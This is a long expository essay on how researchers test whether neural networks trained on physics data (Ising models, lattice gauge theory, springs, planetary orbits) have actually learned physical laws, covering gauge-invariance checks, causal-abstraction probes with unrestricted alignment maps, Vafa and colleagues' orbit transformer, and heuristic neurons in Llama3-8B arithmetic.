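Energy works so well because the configuration S enters the formula for P(S) only through E(S). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a configuration came from one temperature rather than another therefore also depends only on its energy. If the labels depend only on temperature, no classifier can do better on average than the best one that uses only the energy. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports a general proof by Julian Arnold and others that the energy is sufficient for learning the phases of the Ising model.

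The same argument applies to the Ising gauge theory. Counting violated constraints amounts to measuring the energy, so the network could fit Carrasquilla and Melko's labels without learning about topology.

Networks with different architectures can also use different quantities to separate the same phases. In one study of disordered quantum systems that Wetzel and colleagues review, a network with the smallest useful filters separated the phases using the spacing between energy levels. A network with large filters separated them using a previously unknown signature in the same data.

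Even if we know which order parameter the network uses, we don't know its form. The condition |m| > 0.5 is the same as m² > 0.25, and any other strictly increasing function of |m| gives the same labels with a suitable threshold. Wetzel and Scherzer expect their linear relation only near the decision boundary, where any smooth function is approximately linear. So even if a classifier's answers are all correct, we may not be able to tell from them which concept, or which version of it, the network computes.

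### A scrambled magnet

In the ordinary Ising model, the magnetisation is simply the sum of the inputs divided by their number, so a network could find it by luck. Morishita and Todo (2021), in *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter*, removed this advantage. They assigned a random sign τᵢ to each site of a 64 × 64 grid, kept the signs fixed for the whole data set, and multiplied every spin by the sign of its site. The energy becomes

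E = −Σ τᵢτⱼsᵢsⱼ,

and the physics is the same as before. The order parameter is now the size of the average of τᵢsᵢ. The ordinary magnetisation is useless, because even a perfectly ordered grid has about as many spins up as down.

Morishita and Todo trained networks to identify which of nine temperatures a configuration came from. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Network | Quantity it extracts | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, scrambled |
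|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | magnetisation, or its scrambled form | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Convolutional | energy | 95.7% | 94.2% |

The fully connected network did poorly on both versions, probably because eight of the nine temperatures were above the transition, where the magnetisation is close to zero. The energy, by contrast, changes with temperature across the whole range.

Scrambling hardly affected either network. In the fully connected network, the signs of the weights reproduced the pattern of τ. Morishita and Todo read off all 4,096 signs correctly, apart from an overall reversal, in more than 75% of 1,000 runs. For the convolutional network, they recovered the products τᵢτⱼ perfectly in more than 90% of runs.

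This is a very simple example of an unfamiliar encoding. A probe for the ordinary magnetisation would find almost nothing in the scrambled network, although the network computes an exactly equivalent quantity. The networks could learn the signs because the same sign pattern applied to the whole data set. When half the data had one pattern and half another, the fully connected network mainly used the sites where the two patterns agreed, and its accuracy fell to 18.6%.

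### The Polyakov loop

In simulations of the nuclear force, each configuration can be written in a different gauge, so memorising one pattern doesn't help. Lattice gauge theory replaces space and time with a four-dimensional grid and puts a matrix U on each link between neighbouring points. The SU(2) version, a simpler relative of the theory of the strong force, uses 2 × 2 matrices specified by four real numbers a, b, c and d, with a² + b² + c² + d² = 1. A gauge transformation picks any such matrix Ω at each point and replaces the matrix U on the link from x to y with Ωₓ U Ω_y⁻¹, which changes nothing measurable.

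Now take a grid that is two steps long in the time direction and wraps around, so that two links U₀ and U₁ form a closed loop. After a gauge transformation, the trace of their product (the sum of the diagonal entries) is

tr(Ω₀U₀Ω₁⁻¹ Ω₁U₁Ω₀⁻¹) = tr(U₀U₁).

The two middle factors cancel. The outer ones cancel as well, because moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged. This trace is the Polyakov loop, which in general is the trace of the product of all the links along a line that runs in the time direction until it returns to its starting point. Apart from fluctuations, its average over space is zero in the confined phase, where quarks can't be separated, and nonzero in the deconfined phase.

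Wetzel and Scherzer applied their method to a 2 × 8 × 8 × 8 grid, the first number being the time direction. The loss stayed tiny down to a patch of 2 × 1 × 1 × 1. At 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 it jumped to 0.95, worse than guessing. The smallest working patch contains 32 numbers, so they fitted the network's output with a general quadratic formula in 32 variables, which has 561 terms. Four terms dominated:

7.38 a₀a₁ − 7.23 b₀b₁ − 7.30 c₀c₁ − 7.46 d₀d₁.

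The other coefficients that they print are about 0.3 or smaller. If we treat those as errors and the four large ones as equal in size, the result is proportional to

tr(U₀U₁) = 2(a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁).

The network found the Polyakov loop from phase labels alone, which is impressive, but the patch size helped. The total action, which plays the role of the energy here, would separate the two training sets at least as well, by the argument from Bayes' rule. The network couldn't compute the action because it is a sum over small squares of links, and a patch with only one point in space doesn't contain a complete square.

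The formula also lacks an absolute value. In the deconfined phase the average loop is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a network that follows the formula would classify a deconfined configuration with a negative loop as confined. Wetzel and Scherzer started every simulation with all links equal to the identity matrix, and they acknowledge that this biased the samples at strong deconfinement.

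### Changing the gauge and checking the answer

Researchers can use gauge freedom to test a network without having to recognise the quantity it has learned. They can apply a random gauge transformation to the input and run the network again. If the output changes, the network is using something that isn't physical.

Boyda, Chernodub and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-learning physics from unphysics*, applied this test to networks that predict the value of the Polyakov loop. They trained the networks on 9,000 configurations at a single value of the coupling β, which was 4 for SU(2) and 10 for SU(3), the theory with 3 × 3 matrices. Both values are far from the transition. At β = 4 the grid spacing is so small that observing confinement would require a grid about 300 points wide, and theirs had at most 32. For new configurations at lower values of β, the networks' predictions agreed with direct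 calculation within statistical error, including across the transition.

Successful extrapolation is better evidence than high accuracy on familiar data, because the formula for the Polyakov loop is the same at every coupling. A shortcut based on how configurations typically look at β = 4 would probably have failed elsewhere. But the networks were trained to predict the correct values of the loop, so they didn't have to discover it. Boyda and colleagues chose filters that cover the links along the time direction, and they stress that the shape of the filters determines which observable a network can extract. They found it essential to train on data from the different deconfined states, which avoids the problem with the missing absolute value.

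For the gauge test, they took 100 SU(2) configurations at β = 2.5 and applied several random gauge transformations to each. The predicted order parameter stayed the same within its uncertainty. Gerasimeniuk, Chernodub and colleagues (2022), in *Applying machine learning methods to prediction problems of lattice observables*, repeated the test in different phases of the theory with the same outcome. Nothing in the architecture forced the output to be gauge-invariant, so the networks must have learned this from the data, at least approximately. (An average over 100 configurations can hide changes in individual predictions, so it would be stricter to compare each configuration with its own transformed copy.)

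A network that always gives the same answer also passes the test, as does one that computes some other closed loop. The test therefore has to be paired with an accuracy check, and it can't identify the quantity the network learned. But it can rule out a large class of wrong answers without translating the network's variables. It also allows the activations to change as long as the output stays the same, which is appropriate if several activation patterns may represent one physical state.

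### Restricting the answer in advance

Designers can also build gauge symmetry into the network. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) explains that ordinary convolutional networks break the symmetry because they add up contributions from different grid points directly. A matrix at point i changes with Ωᵢ and a matrix at point j with Ωⱼ, so their sum has no consistent behaviour. Rayat, Li and Chern (2026), in *Gauge-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Lattice Gauge Theories*, avoid this by carrying each neighbour's matrix V to point i before adding it:

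Vⱼ → Eᵢⱼ Vⱼ Eⱼᵢ,

where Eᵢⱼ starts out as the link from i to j. The result changes with Ωᵢ alone, like everything else at point i.

Such a network passes the gauge test even with random weights, much as a Hamiltonian network conserves its own H before training. Passing is therefore not evidence of what the network has learned. The design also affects which loops the network can build. The matrices travel out and back along the same link, so repeated steps produce larger loops but none that wind around the whole grid. Rayat and colleagues therefore supply Polyakov loops as separate inputs when a task needs global information, which means those tasks can't test whether the network would discover the Polyakov loop on its own.

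*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the quantities the network can use. The network has parallel branches with filters of different shapes. Each shape corresponds to a spin correlator, which is the product of the spins in that shape, averaged over the grid. A single site gives the magnetisation, and a pair of neighbours gives the Ising energy. A penalty switches off branches that the task doesn't need, and the decision boundary is then a formula in the remaining correlators.

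They applied it to experimental snapshots of magnets made from arrays of up to 64 atoms, with the transition points estimated beforehand by other methods. The resulting formulas contain only measurable quantities, so physicists can check them against theory. Other formulas may also work. Cybiński and colleagues point to the Rashomon effect, in which several quite different models predict equally well, and note that the number of such models grows with the noise in the data.

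## How much translation a test may allow

Cybiński and colleagues could read a formula from their phase classifier because they had limited it to a short list of quantities. Most trained networks have no such limits, so a researcher who looks for a law in one has to translate its activations into known variables. For the sheared spring, adding the cube of the velocity to a linear probe was enough. Since a law could be in any variables, other networks may need a more flexible probe, but if the probe can be any function, a researcher can find any law in almost any network, including one that has learned nothing.

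### Newman's objection and Putnam's rock

Philosophers faced this problem long before neural networks were used in physics. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts relate to one another and not what they are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that any collection of things can be organised to have a given structure if it has the right number of members. Knowing the structure would then tell us only how many things there are. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) concludes that this is true only if Russell is read as claiming that some relations or other have the structure. On another reading, we know the structure of the relations between things but not which things they relate, and this is far from trivial. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) also argues that Newman's objection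 doesn't show that structural claims are uninformative.

A claim about a network is more informative if the researcher has to use the network's own rule for advancing its state. Even then, the translation needs limits. Suppose f advances a spring by 0.5 time units, and g doubles both x and p. Both leave the origin fixed. From any other state, f moves the spring around a closed curve, while g moves the state away from the origin without bound. Each of these states belongs to an infinite sequence that never repeats, in the spring's case because 0.5 radians isn't a rational fraction of a full turn. Both systems have equally many such sequences, so we can pair them off arbitrarily and match them step by step. The resulting map h satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) everywhere, but it isn't continuous, so requiring a topological conjugacy excludes it.

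Hilary Putnam's 1988 example was a rock, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the construction. A finite-state automaton is a set of states with a rule for which state follows which. A simple one alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's surroundings keep changing it, so over seven minutes it passes through seven different physical conditions, one per minute. If "A" means being in the first, third, fifth or seventh condition, and "B" means being in one of the others, the rock has run the automaton. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

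Chalmers replies that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. The rock would have to go from A to B even if the weather had been different, and it would need the right transitions for states it never visited. But he concedes that a system can meet this requirement with just a clock, which reliably passes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The dial can select the starting state and the clock can count the steps, so the system implements every automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs, a record of all past inputs can replace the clock. A device that always outputs zero, together with a dial and such a record, implements a program that tests numbers for primality and then outputs zero whatever the result.

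His solution is to divide the automaton's state into components and require a separate physical region for each. A false implementation would then have to copy the entire previous state into every component. With three components, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. If the regions didn't have to be separate, each component could be an arbitrary function of the whole system, and the division into components would add no structure. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the sequence of states from a single run. His argument is a good reason not to match a law to a fixed set of recorded activations.

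### Swapping variables between runs

Interpretability researchers have a test that goes beyond recorded runs. It comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which counts an algorithm as a description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change to the activations. For a network that predicts a spring's next position, the test might work like this:

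1. Run the network on a base input and on a source input, and record one layer's activations each time.
2. Translate both sets of activations with an alignment map φ, an invertible function whose outputs include some numbers that are supposed to encode the momentum.
3. Replace those numbers in the base run with the ones from the source run.
4. Translate back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish its calculation.

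Suppose the base state is x = 1 and p = 0, and the source state has p = −1. The swap should make the network continue from x = 1 and p = −1. For a step of 0.5 time units, it should predict a position of 0.878 − 0.479, or about 0.398.

This procedure is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method that trains φ by gradient descent to raise this accuracy. They used linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

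### A theorem about unlimited maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if φ can be any invertible function. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation pattern that leads to it without a tie.
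- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm its own place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

For any algorithm that solves the same task, there is then an alignment map that gives a perfect score on all swaps between runs.

The proof constructs φ in two parts, starting with the activation patterns that arise without a swap in that layer. There are only countably many of these patterns, so φ can map each one to a list of numbers that differs from every other list in every position. The number in any one position then identifies the whole pattern, and so determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

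The second part deals with swaps, which produce lists whose numbers come from different runs. In general, no ordinary run produces such a list, so φ⁻¹ doesn't yet have a value for it and we can choose one. The list is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, so we choose an activation pattern that makes the rest of the network give that answer. If one output is strictly the highest, it stays highest under any small enough change in activations, so uncountably many patterns are suitable. Only countably many lists need a pattern, so an unused one is always available.

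The map has already carried out the algorithm, and the network only outputs the result. The construction also copies everything into every component, which Chalmers thought would take too much room. Here the copies need no extra space because a real number has infinitely many digits. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. It also concerns networks that choose among separate outputs, so it would cover a trajectory predictor only if the predictor's outputs were rounded. But it shows that a perfect score from an unrestricted map is no evidence for one algorithm over another. With such a map, a researcher could "confirm" that a network calculates a spring's force or, just as easily, that it calculates energy and phase instead.

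### What the maps could learn

Training may be unable to find a perfect map even if one exists. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three types of map: the identity, which uses individual neurons as they are; linear maps; and RevNets, which are invertible nonlinear networks of adjustable size.

One task was to decide, from four short vectors, whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. A small trained network did this with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the score for an algorithm that works out the two equalities separately fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. The drop disappeared when a RevNet replaced the linear maps. The linear result alone might suggest that this layer no longer holds the two equalities as separate variables.

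The most complex alignment maps scored over 80% on randomly initialised networks in the best of five runs. Guessing would give about 50%, because the answer is either true or false. A network with random weights has learned nothing about equality, so the knowledge of equality must have come from the alignment map.

The maps did not work for every algorithm. One that carries the first vector forward and does everything else in one step scored only around 50% on new data with all three types of map. A RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1,280,000 examples its training accuracy didn't exceed 55%. The map that the theorem proves to exist is close to a lookup table, and this RevNet was too small to hold it.

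The other main test used Pythia language models on indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads a sentence in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, are introduced and Kristi then gives something to someone, and it has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable that records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With RevNets, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training.

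The results are more encouraging for the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% throughout training, so its score was no evidence that the model had learned the task. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern intuitively favours linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

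The score was low when the test sentences used names the map had not been trained on, so the perfect scores depended on familiar names.

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of fixed network behaviours and found several kinds of ambiguity. Different parts of a network could reproduce the same behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, several algorithms could align with one network, and one algorithm could align with different subspaces of its activations. Some of this ambiguity is harmless in physics, because if two algorithms are the same law in different variables, a network that aligns with one should align with the other. It matters when the algorithms predict different results for untested states or swaps.

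### A network that stores only the starting point

Consider a network layer that holds three numbers: a spring's initial position x₀, its initial velocity v₀ and the time t. At each step the network adds Δt to t and leaves the other two alone. The layer contains no force and no stiffness. But a decoder that calculates

−(x₀ cos t + v₀ sin t)

gives the correct force at every moment, with an R² of 1. For a pendulum or a solar system, the decoder could integrate Newton's equations numerically from the stored starting values and read off every force along the way.

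The decoder did the physics. To see this, replace its formula with

−4(x₀ cos 2t + ½v₀ sin 2t).

This is the force on a spring of stiffness 4 that started in the same way, and a decoder can compute it just as accurately from the same three numbers. Each decoder is also a valid many-to-one translation of the network's rule (add Δt to the clock) into the decoder's own law. This is Chalmers's clock and dial, with the starting values as the dial. The post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a similar point about a list of consecutive integers. We can match each step of any program to an integer, but the mapping then only lists the program's steps.

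If the whole network outputs correct later positions, its other layers must compute them from the starting values and the time, so the law is in those layers. If only the researcher's decoder can compute those positions, the network hasn't learned the law.

### Ways to limit the translation

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. This restriction has some theoretical support where noise or the network's structure determines the variables up to a linear change. Elsewhere, a test limited to linear maps rejects exact laws in curved coordinates. For example, the sheared spring is stored as a = x + v³ and b = v. In the earlier swap, the base state has a = 1 and b = 0, and the source supplies b = −1. The network then holds a = 1 and b = −1, which means x = 2, so it predicts a position of about 1.276 instead of 0.398. No linear map makes all such swaps give the correct result. Sutter and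 colleagues also cite evidence of nonlinear representations in language models, and recommend choosing the type of map case by case.

A limit on the translation's complexity allows some curvature. Earlier research on probes proposed plotting accuracy against complexity, or penalizing a probe for the length of its description. Such a limit is hard to set in physics because the laws are short. A program that integrates Newton's equations takes a few lines, and many legitimate changes of coordinates take more. Running time is probably a better measure, since a relabelling takes about the same time for every state, while an integrator needs more steps as t grows. The spring is an exception because its motion has a simple formula. But any tight limit will reject some correct encodings. For example, the exact linear encoding of a lightly damped pendulum requires a phase shift that turns many times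 between small and wide swings.

Another option is to run the same search on an untrained network and count only how much better the trained one scores. This control would have exposed the eight-layer RevNet. But if a network for a spring takes x and p as inputs, a wide untrained version usually keeps them easy to read out, so a probe finds the force there too. The trained network can then hardly score higher, even if it has learned the law.

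Researchers can also control for the power of the decoder by training it on a wrong law. Here the decoder would be trained to predict the forces on a stiffness-4 spring with the same starting values. If the layer holds only x₀, v₀ and t, the decoder does as well on the wrong law as on the correct one, which shows that the decoder is doing the physics. If the layer holds only the present x and p, the decoder fails on the wrong law, because the elapsed time can't be recovered from the present state. However, a transformer may also store each snapshot's position in the sequence, which gives t. A powerful decoder could then use x, p and t to run the motion back to the start and forward again under the wrong law, so the control would reject a correct encoding.

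The limit that seems to suit physics best is to allow only smooth, invertible relabellings of states that fit the network's own rule for advancing its activations. Such a relabelling can be strongly curved, but it can't change the period of an orbit. If we feed an untrained network's predictions back into it, the motion almost certainly won't have a period of 2π at every amplitude, and no such relabelling can give it one. The stored starting point also fails, because the layer holds different numbers at t = 0 and t = 2π even though the spring is in the same state.

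This limit wrongly rejects networks that store more than the present state, unless the researcher treats activation patterns that lead to the same later predictions as equivalent. A network that stores the starting point can then pass, but only if its own later layers calculate the motion correctly.

A test that allows any smooth relabelling can also be too permissive. Suppose a body moves along a line toward a centre that repels it, slows down and turns back. We can label each state by its energy and the time before or after the turning point. The energy stays constant and the time increases at a rate of 1, whether the repulsion falls with the square or the cube of the distance. The two laws are therefore smoothly conjugate, and we can't distinguish them by period because the motion never repeats. To distinguish them, the researcher has to require that the network's output match the measured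 distance.

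## Telling one law from a patchwork of local rules

The tests so far look for a single relabelling that works for every state. But a network might use one rule for wide swings and another for narrow ones. It may then have learned only a patchwork of rules that each fit one slice of the data and don't follow from one law. Or it may have learned one law but stored it in different variables in different regions. Using several sets of variables isn't necessarily a fault, because some laws can't be written without them. The standard example is the field of a magnetic monopole.

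### One field, two potentials

A magnetic monopole would be an isolated north or south pole. Nobody has found one, but the theory is well understood. The field B points straight out from the monopole and has strength g/(4πr²) at distance r, so the total flux through any sphere around it is g.

Yang (1977), in *Magnetic Monopoles, Fiber Bundles, and Gauge Fields*, proves that no single smooth vector potential A describes this field on the whole sphere. If one did, then by Stokes's theorem its integral around the equator would equal the upward flux of B through either hemisphere, since the equator bounds both. But that flux is g/2 through the northern hemisphere and −g/2 through the southern, where the field points down, and the integral can't equal both.

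In 1975 Yang and Tai Tsun Wu solved this problem by using two potentials. Yang compares the method to mapping the globe. Latitude and longitude break down at the poles, although nothing is wrong with the globe there, so he covers it with two overlapping rubber sheets that each have their own grid. Harvey, in *Magnetic Monopoles, Duality, and Supersymmetry*, writes out the two potentials. Both point along circles of latitude. With α for the angle from the north pole, they are

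A_N = (g/4πr) (1 − cos α)/sin α

A_S = −(g/4πr) (1 + cos α)/sin α.

A_N is smooth everywhere except below the south pole, and A_S everywhere except above the north pole. Their difference is g/(2πr sin α), which is the gradient of χ = gφ/2π, where φ is the longitude, so they differ by a gauge transformation and give the same field wherever both apply. On the equator they are equally large and point in opposite directions, so someone who compared only the potentials would wrongly conclude that the two rules contradict each other.

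This agreement is possible only for certain values of g. In quantum mechanics, switching potentials also shifts the phase of an electron's wave function by eχ, where e is the electron's charge (in units where Planck's constant is 2π). On one trip around the equator χ grows by g, so the wave function matches up only if eg is a whole multiple of 2π. For any other value of g, each potential works in its own region but the two descriptions can't be joined. *Foundations of Wilson lines and loops* (2026) explains a further condition that applies wherever three patches overlap, which is that going from patch 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 must change nothing.

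Yang uses a paper loop and a Möbius strip to show why the joins matter. If we cut each into two pieces, the pieces look the same, and only the way they were joined distinguishes the loop from the strip.

Suppose a network likewise stores a spring's energy and phase during ordinary swings but switches to position and momentum close to rest, where the phase is undefined. It has two encodings of one law, provided that both predict the same future positions wherever both apply. In general, the encodings must agree wherever they overlap, except for differences that don't affect anything measurable. A network must meet this criterion to have learned the right law, but meeting it isn't enough, because two rules can agree where they overlap and still be wrong.

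### A transformer trained on orbits

The best-known claim that a network has learned a patchwork of physics comes from Vafa and colleagues. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences (about 20 billion tokens), each describing a different solar system with one to ten planets. Half the sequences recorded positions weekly and half every six months. On held-out systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when the network predicted 100 steps ahead.

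Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics or only how to continue orbits. Their inductive bias probe tests how a network learns rather than what information it stores. Many functions fit a small data set, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. A network that has learned a theory should extrapolate from a few examples in ways the theory allows.

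The procedure is simplest when the system has finitely many states and the outputs are 0 or 1:

1. Assign a random output to every state, and pick a small set of inputs labelled accordingly.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on that set, and record its predictions for other inputs.
3. Repeat with many random assignments.

Two scores summarise the results. Writing m(x) for a fine-tuned copy's prediction on input x, they are

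R-IB = the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state

D-IB = 1 minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when they lead to different states,

rescaled so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. A network that always gives the same answer has a high R-IB, but its D-IB is poor.

Planets have a continuous range of states, so the orbital version uses distances. It measures how far apart the predictions for two inputs are, averaged over many fine-tuned copies of the network, and compares this with the same distance for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. A plot of the network's distances against the oracle's should follow a 45-degree line. Vafa and colleagues used 100 data sets of 100 examples each, and the plot was far from that line. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

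### Five formulas for the force

They next fine-tuned the network to output forces. They gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to giving the network its coordinates as 7,000 separate bins.

A larger experiment used the size of the force in 10,000 two-body systems. Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to the network's outputs, using the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r as variables. They did this for five samples and found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's m₁m₂/r²:

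| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

The oracle's outputs gave the correct law for all five samples. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relied on piecemeal heuristics rather than a universal law, and used different laws of gravitation for different slices of data.

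### Do the variables matter after all?

A network that had learned gravity in unfamiliar variables might also fail these tests. Vafa and colleagues say that their probe is insensitive to equivalent representations, because it depends only on which inputs lead to the same state. This is right for the finite version. Relabelling the states doesn't change which inputs share a state, and the outputs are random, so no labelling has an advantage.

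In the orbital test, though, the target outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state (positions, velocities and masses). A function that is linear in these variables is usually nonlinear in others. For example, two springs with equal energies and phases of 0.05 and 6.23 radians have nearly the same position and momentum, because 6.23 is just short of a full turn. A network that stores the phase as a plain number holds very different values for the two springs, and after fine-tuning on a few examples it may well give very different outputs. It would then make different predictions for similar states, the pattern Vafa and colleagues observed, despite having learned the spring's law exactly. If the targets were linear in energy and phase instead, a network that stores position and momentum would do badly.

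The symbolic regression also used Newtonian variables, but this matters less because it described the network's output as a function of measurable quantities. If a network had learned to convert its internal variables into forces, the regression would yield m₁m₂/r² whatever those variables were. The encoding affects only how easily the network learns the conversion from a limited number of examples.

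A more serious problem is that the trajectories contained almost no information about the planets' masses. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which varied by a factor of up to 10,000 in the simulations, but a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same orbit around a star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The network would still have had to recognise each of 1,000 systems and remember a separate constant for it. The oracle received the masses directly and averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled states.

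Missing masses can't explain all the failures. Scaling the force vectors for our solar system so that the largest in each sequence had length 1 removed the masses, but the predictions were still poor. In another variant, the two bodies had masses from the same range and moved around their common centre, so both masses affected the motion. The regression then produced m₁/eʳ.

### What the variation between samples means

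Unfamiliar variables can't explain why the five formulas differ. A fixed law assigns one force to each physical state, whatever variables it is written in, so a reliable search should find about the same formula in every sample.

But a patchwork doesn't explain the differences either. According to the paper's appendix, the five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, apparently with the same fine-tuned network. (The caption of the published table instead suggests a separate fine-tuning for each sample.) Random draws from one set contain the same mixture of systems, so even a patchwork should give roughly the same best formula each time. The more likely cause is the formula search. Three of the five formulas don't contain r at all, and since they are cosines of a sine or cosine, they always lie between 0.54 and 1, while the true forces vary by factors of thousands. A search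 easily returns such formulas when the outputs have no simple relation to the variables it is given.

The experiment does show that the fine-tuned network's outputs don't follow Newton's law. To show that the network uses different laws in different slices of the data, one would have to divide the data by some physical property, such as orbit size, and find that the formula stays the same across repeated samples within a slice but changes from one slice to the next.

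### Tests of coherence

Several other tests could reveal a patchwork without requiring anyone to identify a network's internal variables.

One test is to compare two short steps with a single long one. Under a single law, advancing the system twice by 0.5 time units must give the same result as advancing it once by 1 time unit. A spring's next position is its latest position times a multiplier, minus the position before that. If the multiplier is M for one step length, it must be M² − 2 for twice that length. It is 1.755 for steps of 0.5, so it must be 1.081 for steps of 1. A network that had fitted the two step lengths separately might have 1.755 and 1.10. Both are nearly right, but the two predictions would be half a cycle apart after about 43 cycles. Vafa and colleagues' transformer suits this test because it learned both weekly and half-yearly steps, so a researcher could compare 26 weekly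 steps with one half-yearly step.

Physical constants should also be the same in every slice. For planets around one star, the cube of the orbit's size divided by the square of its period gives the star's mass, if we measure size in Earth–Sun distances, time in years and mass in solar masses. Suppose a network continues an orbit of size 1 with a period of 1 year and an orbit of size 4 with a period of 7.5 years. The inner orbit gives a mass of 1 for the star, and the outer orbit gives 1.14. The researcher should repeat the measurement within each slice to learn how much the estimates vary by chance.

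Conserved quantities can be used to check whether local rules fit together consistently. Imagine a network that models a spring with stiffness 1 while the mass moves outward and 1.01 while it moves back. Each rule is almost exactly right and conserves its own energy. But every half cycle, the mass returns to the centre with 1% more energy than it had when it left, so its energy doubles in about 35 cycles. A conserved quantity may take different values in two regions, just as potentials may differ by a gauge transformation, as long as the conversion between them is always the same and a round trip restores the original value.

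A network can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, if it uses stiffness 1 to the left of the centre and 1.21 to the right, its steps combine correctly and it conserves an energy, but its constants differ. A real spring could also have two stiffnesses, so unequal constants are evidence of a patchwork only if the true system has a single constant.

Passing all three tests doesn't show that the law is correct. If a network made gravity 10% too strong everywhere, its predictions would be wrong but coherent, and every planet would give the same star mass, 10% too high. A network that predicts very accurately will also pass the tests on familiar inputs, however it works, because the true motion is coherent. The tests are most informative outside the training range, where either kind of network may make errors, but the errors will be consistent with one another only if the network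 uses a single law.

Tests of transfer to new tasks go further by requiring outputs the network wasn't trained to produce, but their results are harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues ran the finite version of their probe on networks that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. This pretraining didn't improve their transformer's scores. R-IB went from 0.71 to 0.70, and D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. But when the task was to say which colour had more tiles, pretraining raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. The probe labels boards at random, whereas the majority colour is a simple function of the board, so it may be far easier to learn.

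Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report only the magnitudes of its correlations with accuracy on three new tasks, which are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same magnitudes, but all three are negative, so higher ratios went with lower accuracy. One untrained network with an extreme ratio contributes heavily to these negative correlations. This is a reason to measure transfer directly, on tasks that matter physically, and to vary the number of examples.

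The transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same output if they allowed the same legal moves (a D-IB of 0.46, against 0.63 for boards with different legal moves). It seems to have learned mainly what its training required, which is less than the full state of the game but not a collection of unrelated rules.

### Heuristics in arithmetic

Local rules are easier to see in arithmetic, because the correct law is simple and researchers can examine individual neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how the language model Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability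 of answers in that range.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to such patterns. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. They concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm.

However, overlapping rules can add up to an exact procedure. If one neuron favours results from 150 to 159 and another favours results that end in 8, only 158 satisfies both. When the model made mistakes, more heuristic neurons applied on average than when it was right, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less. The mistakes therefore weren't due to a lack of rules. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the patterns themselves, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise.

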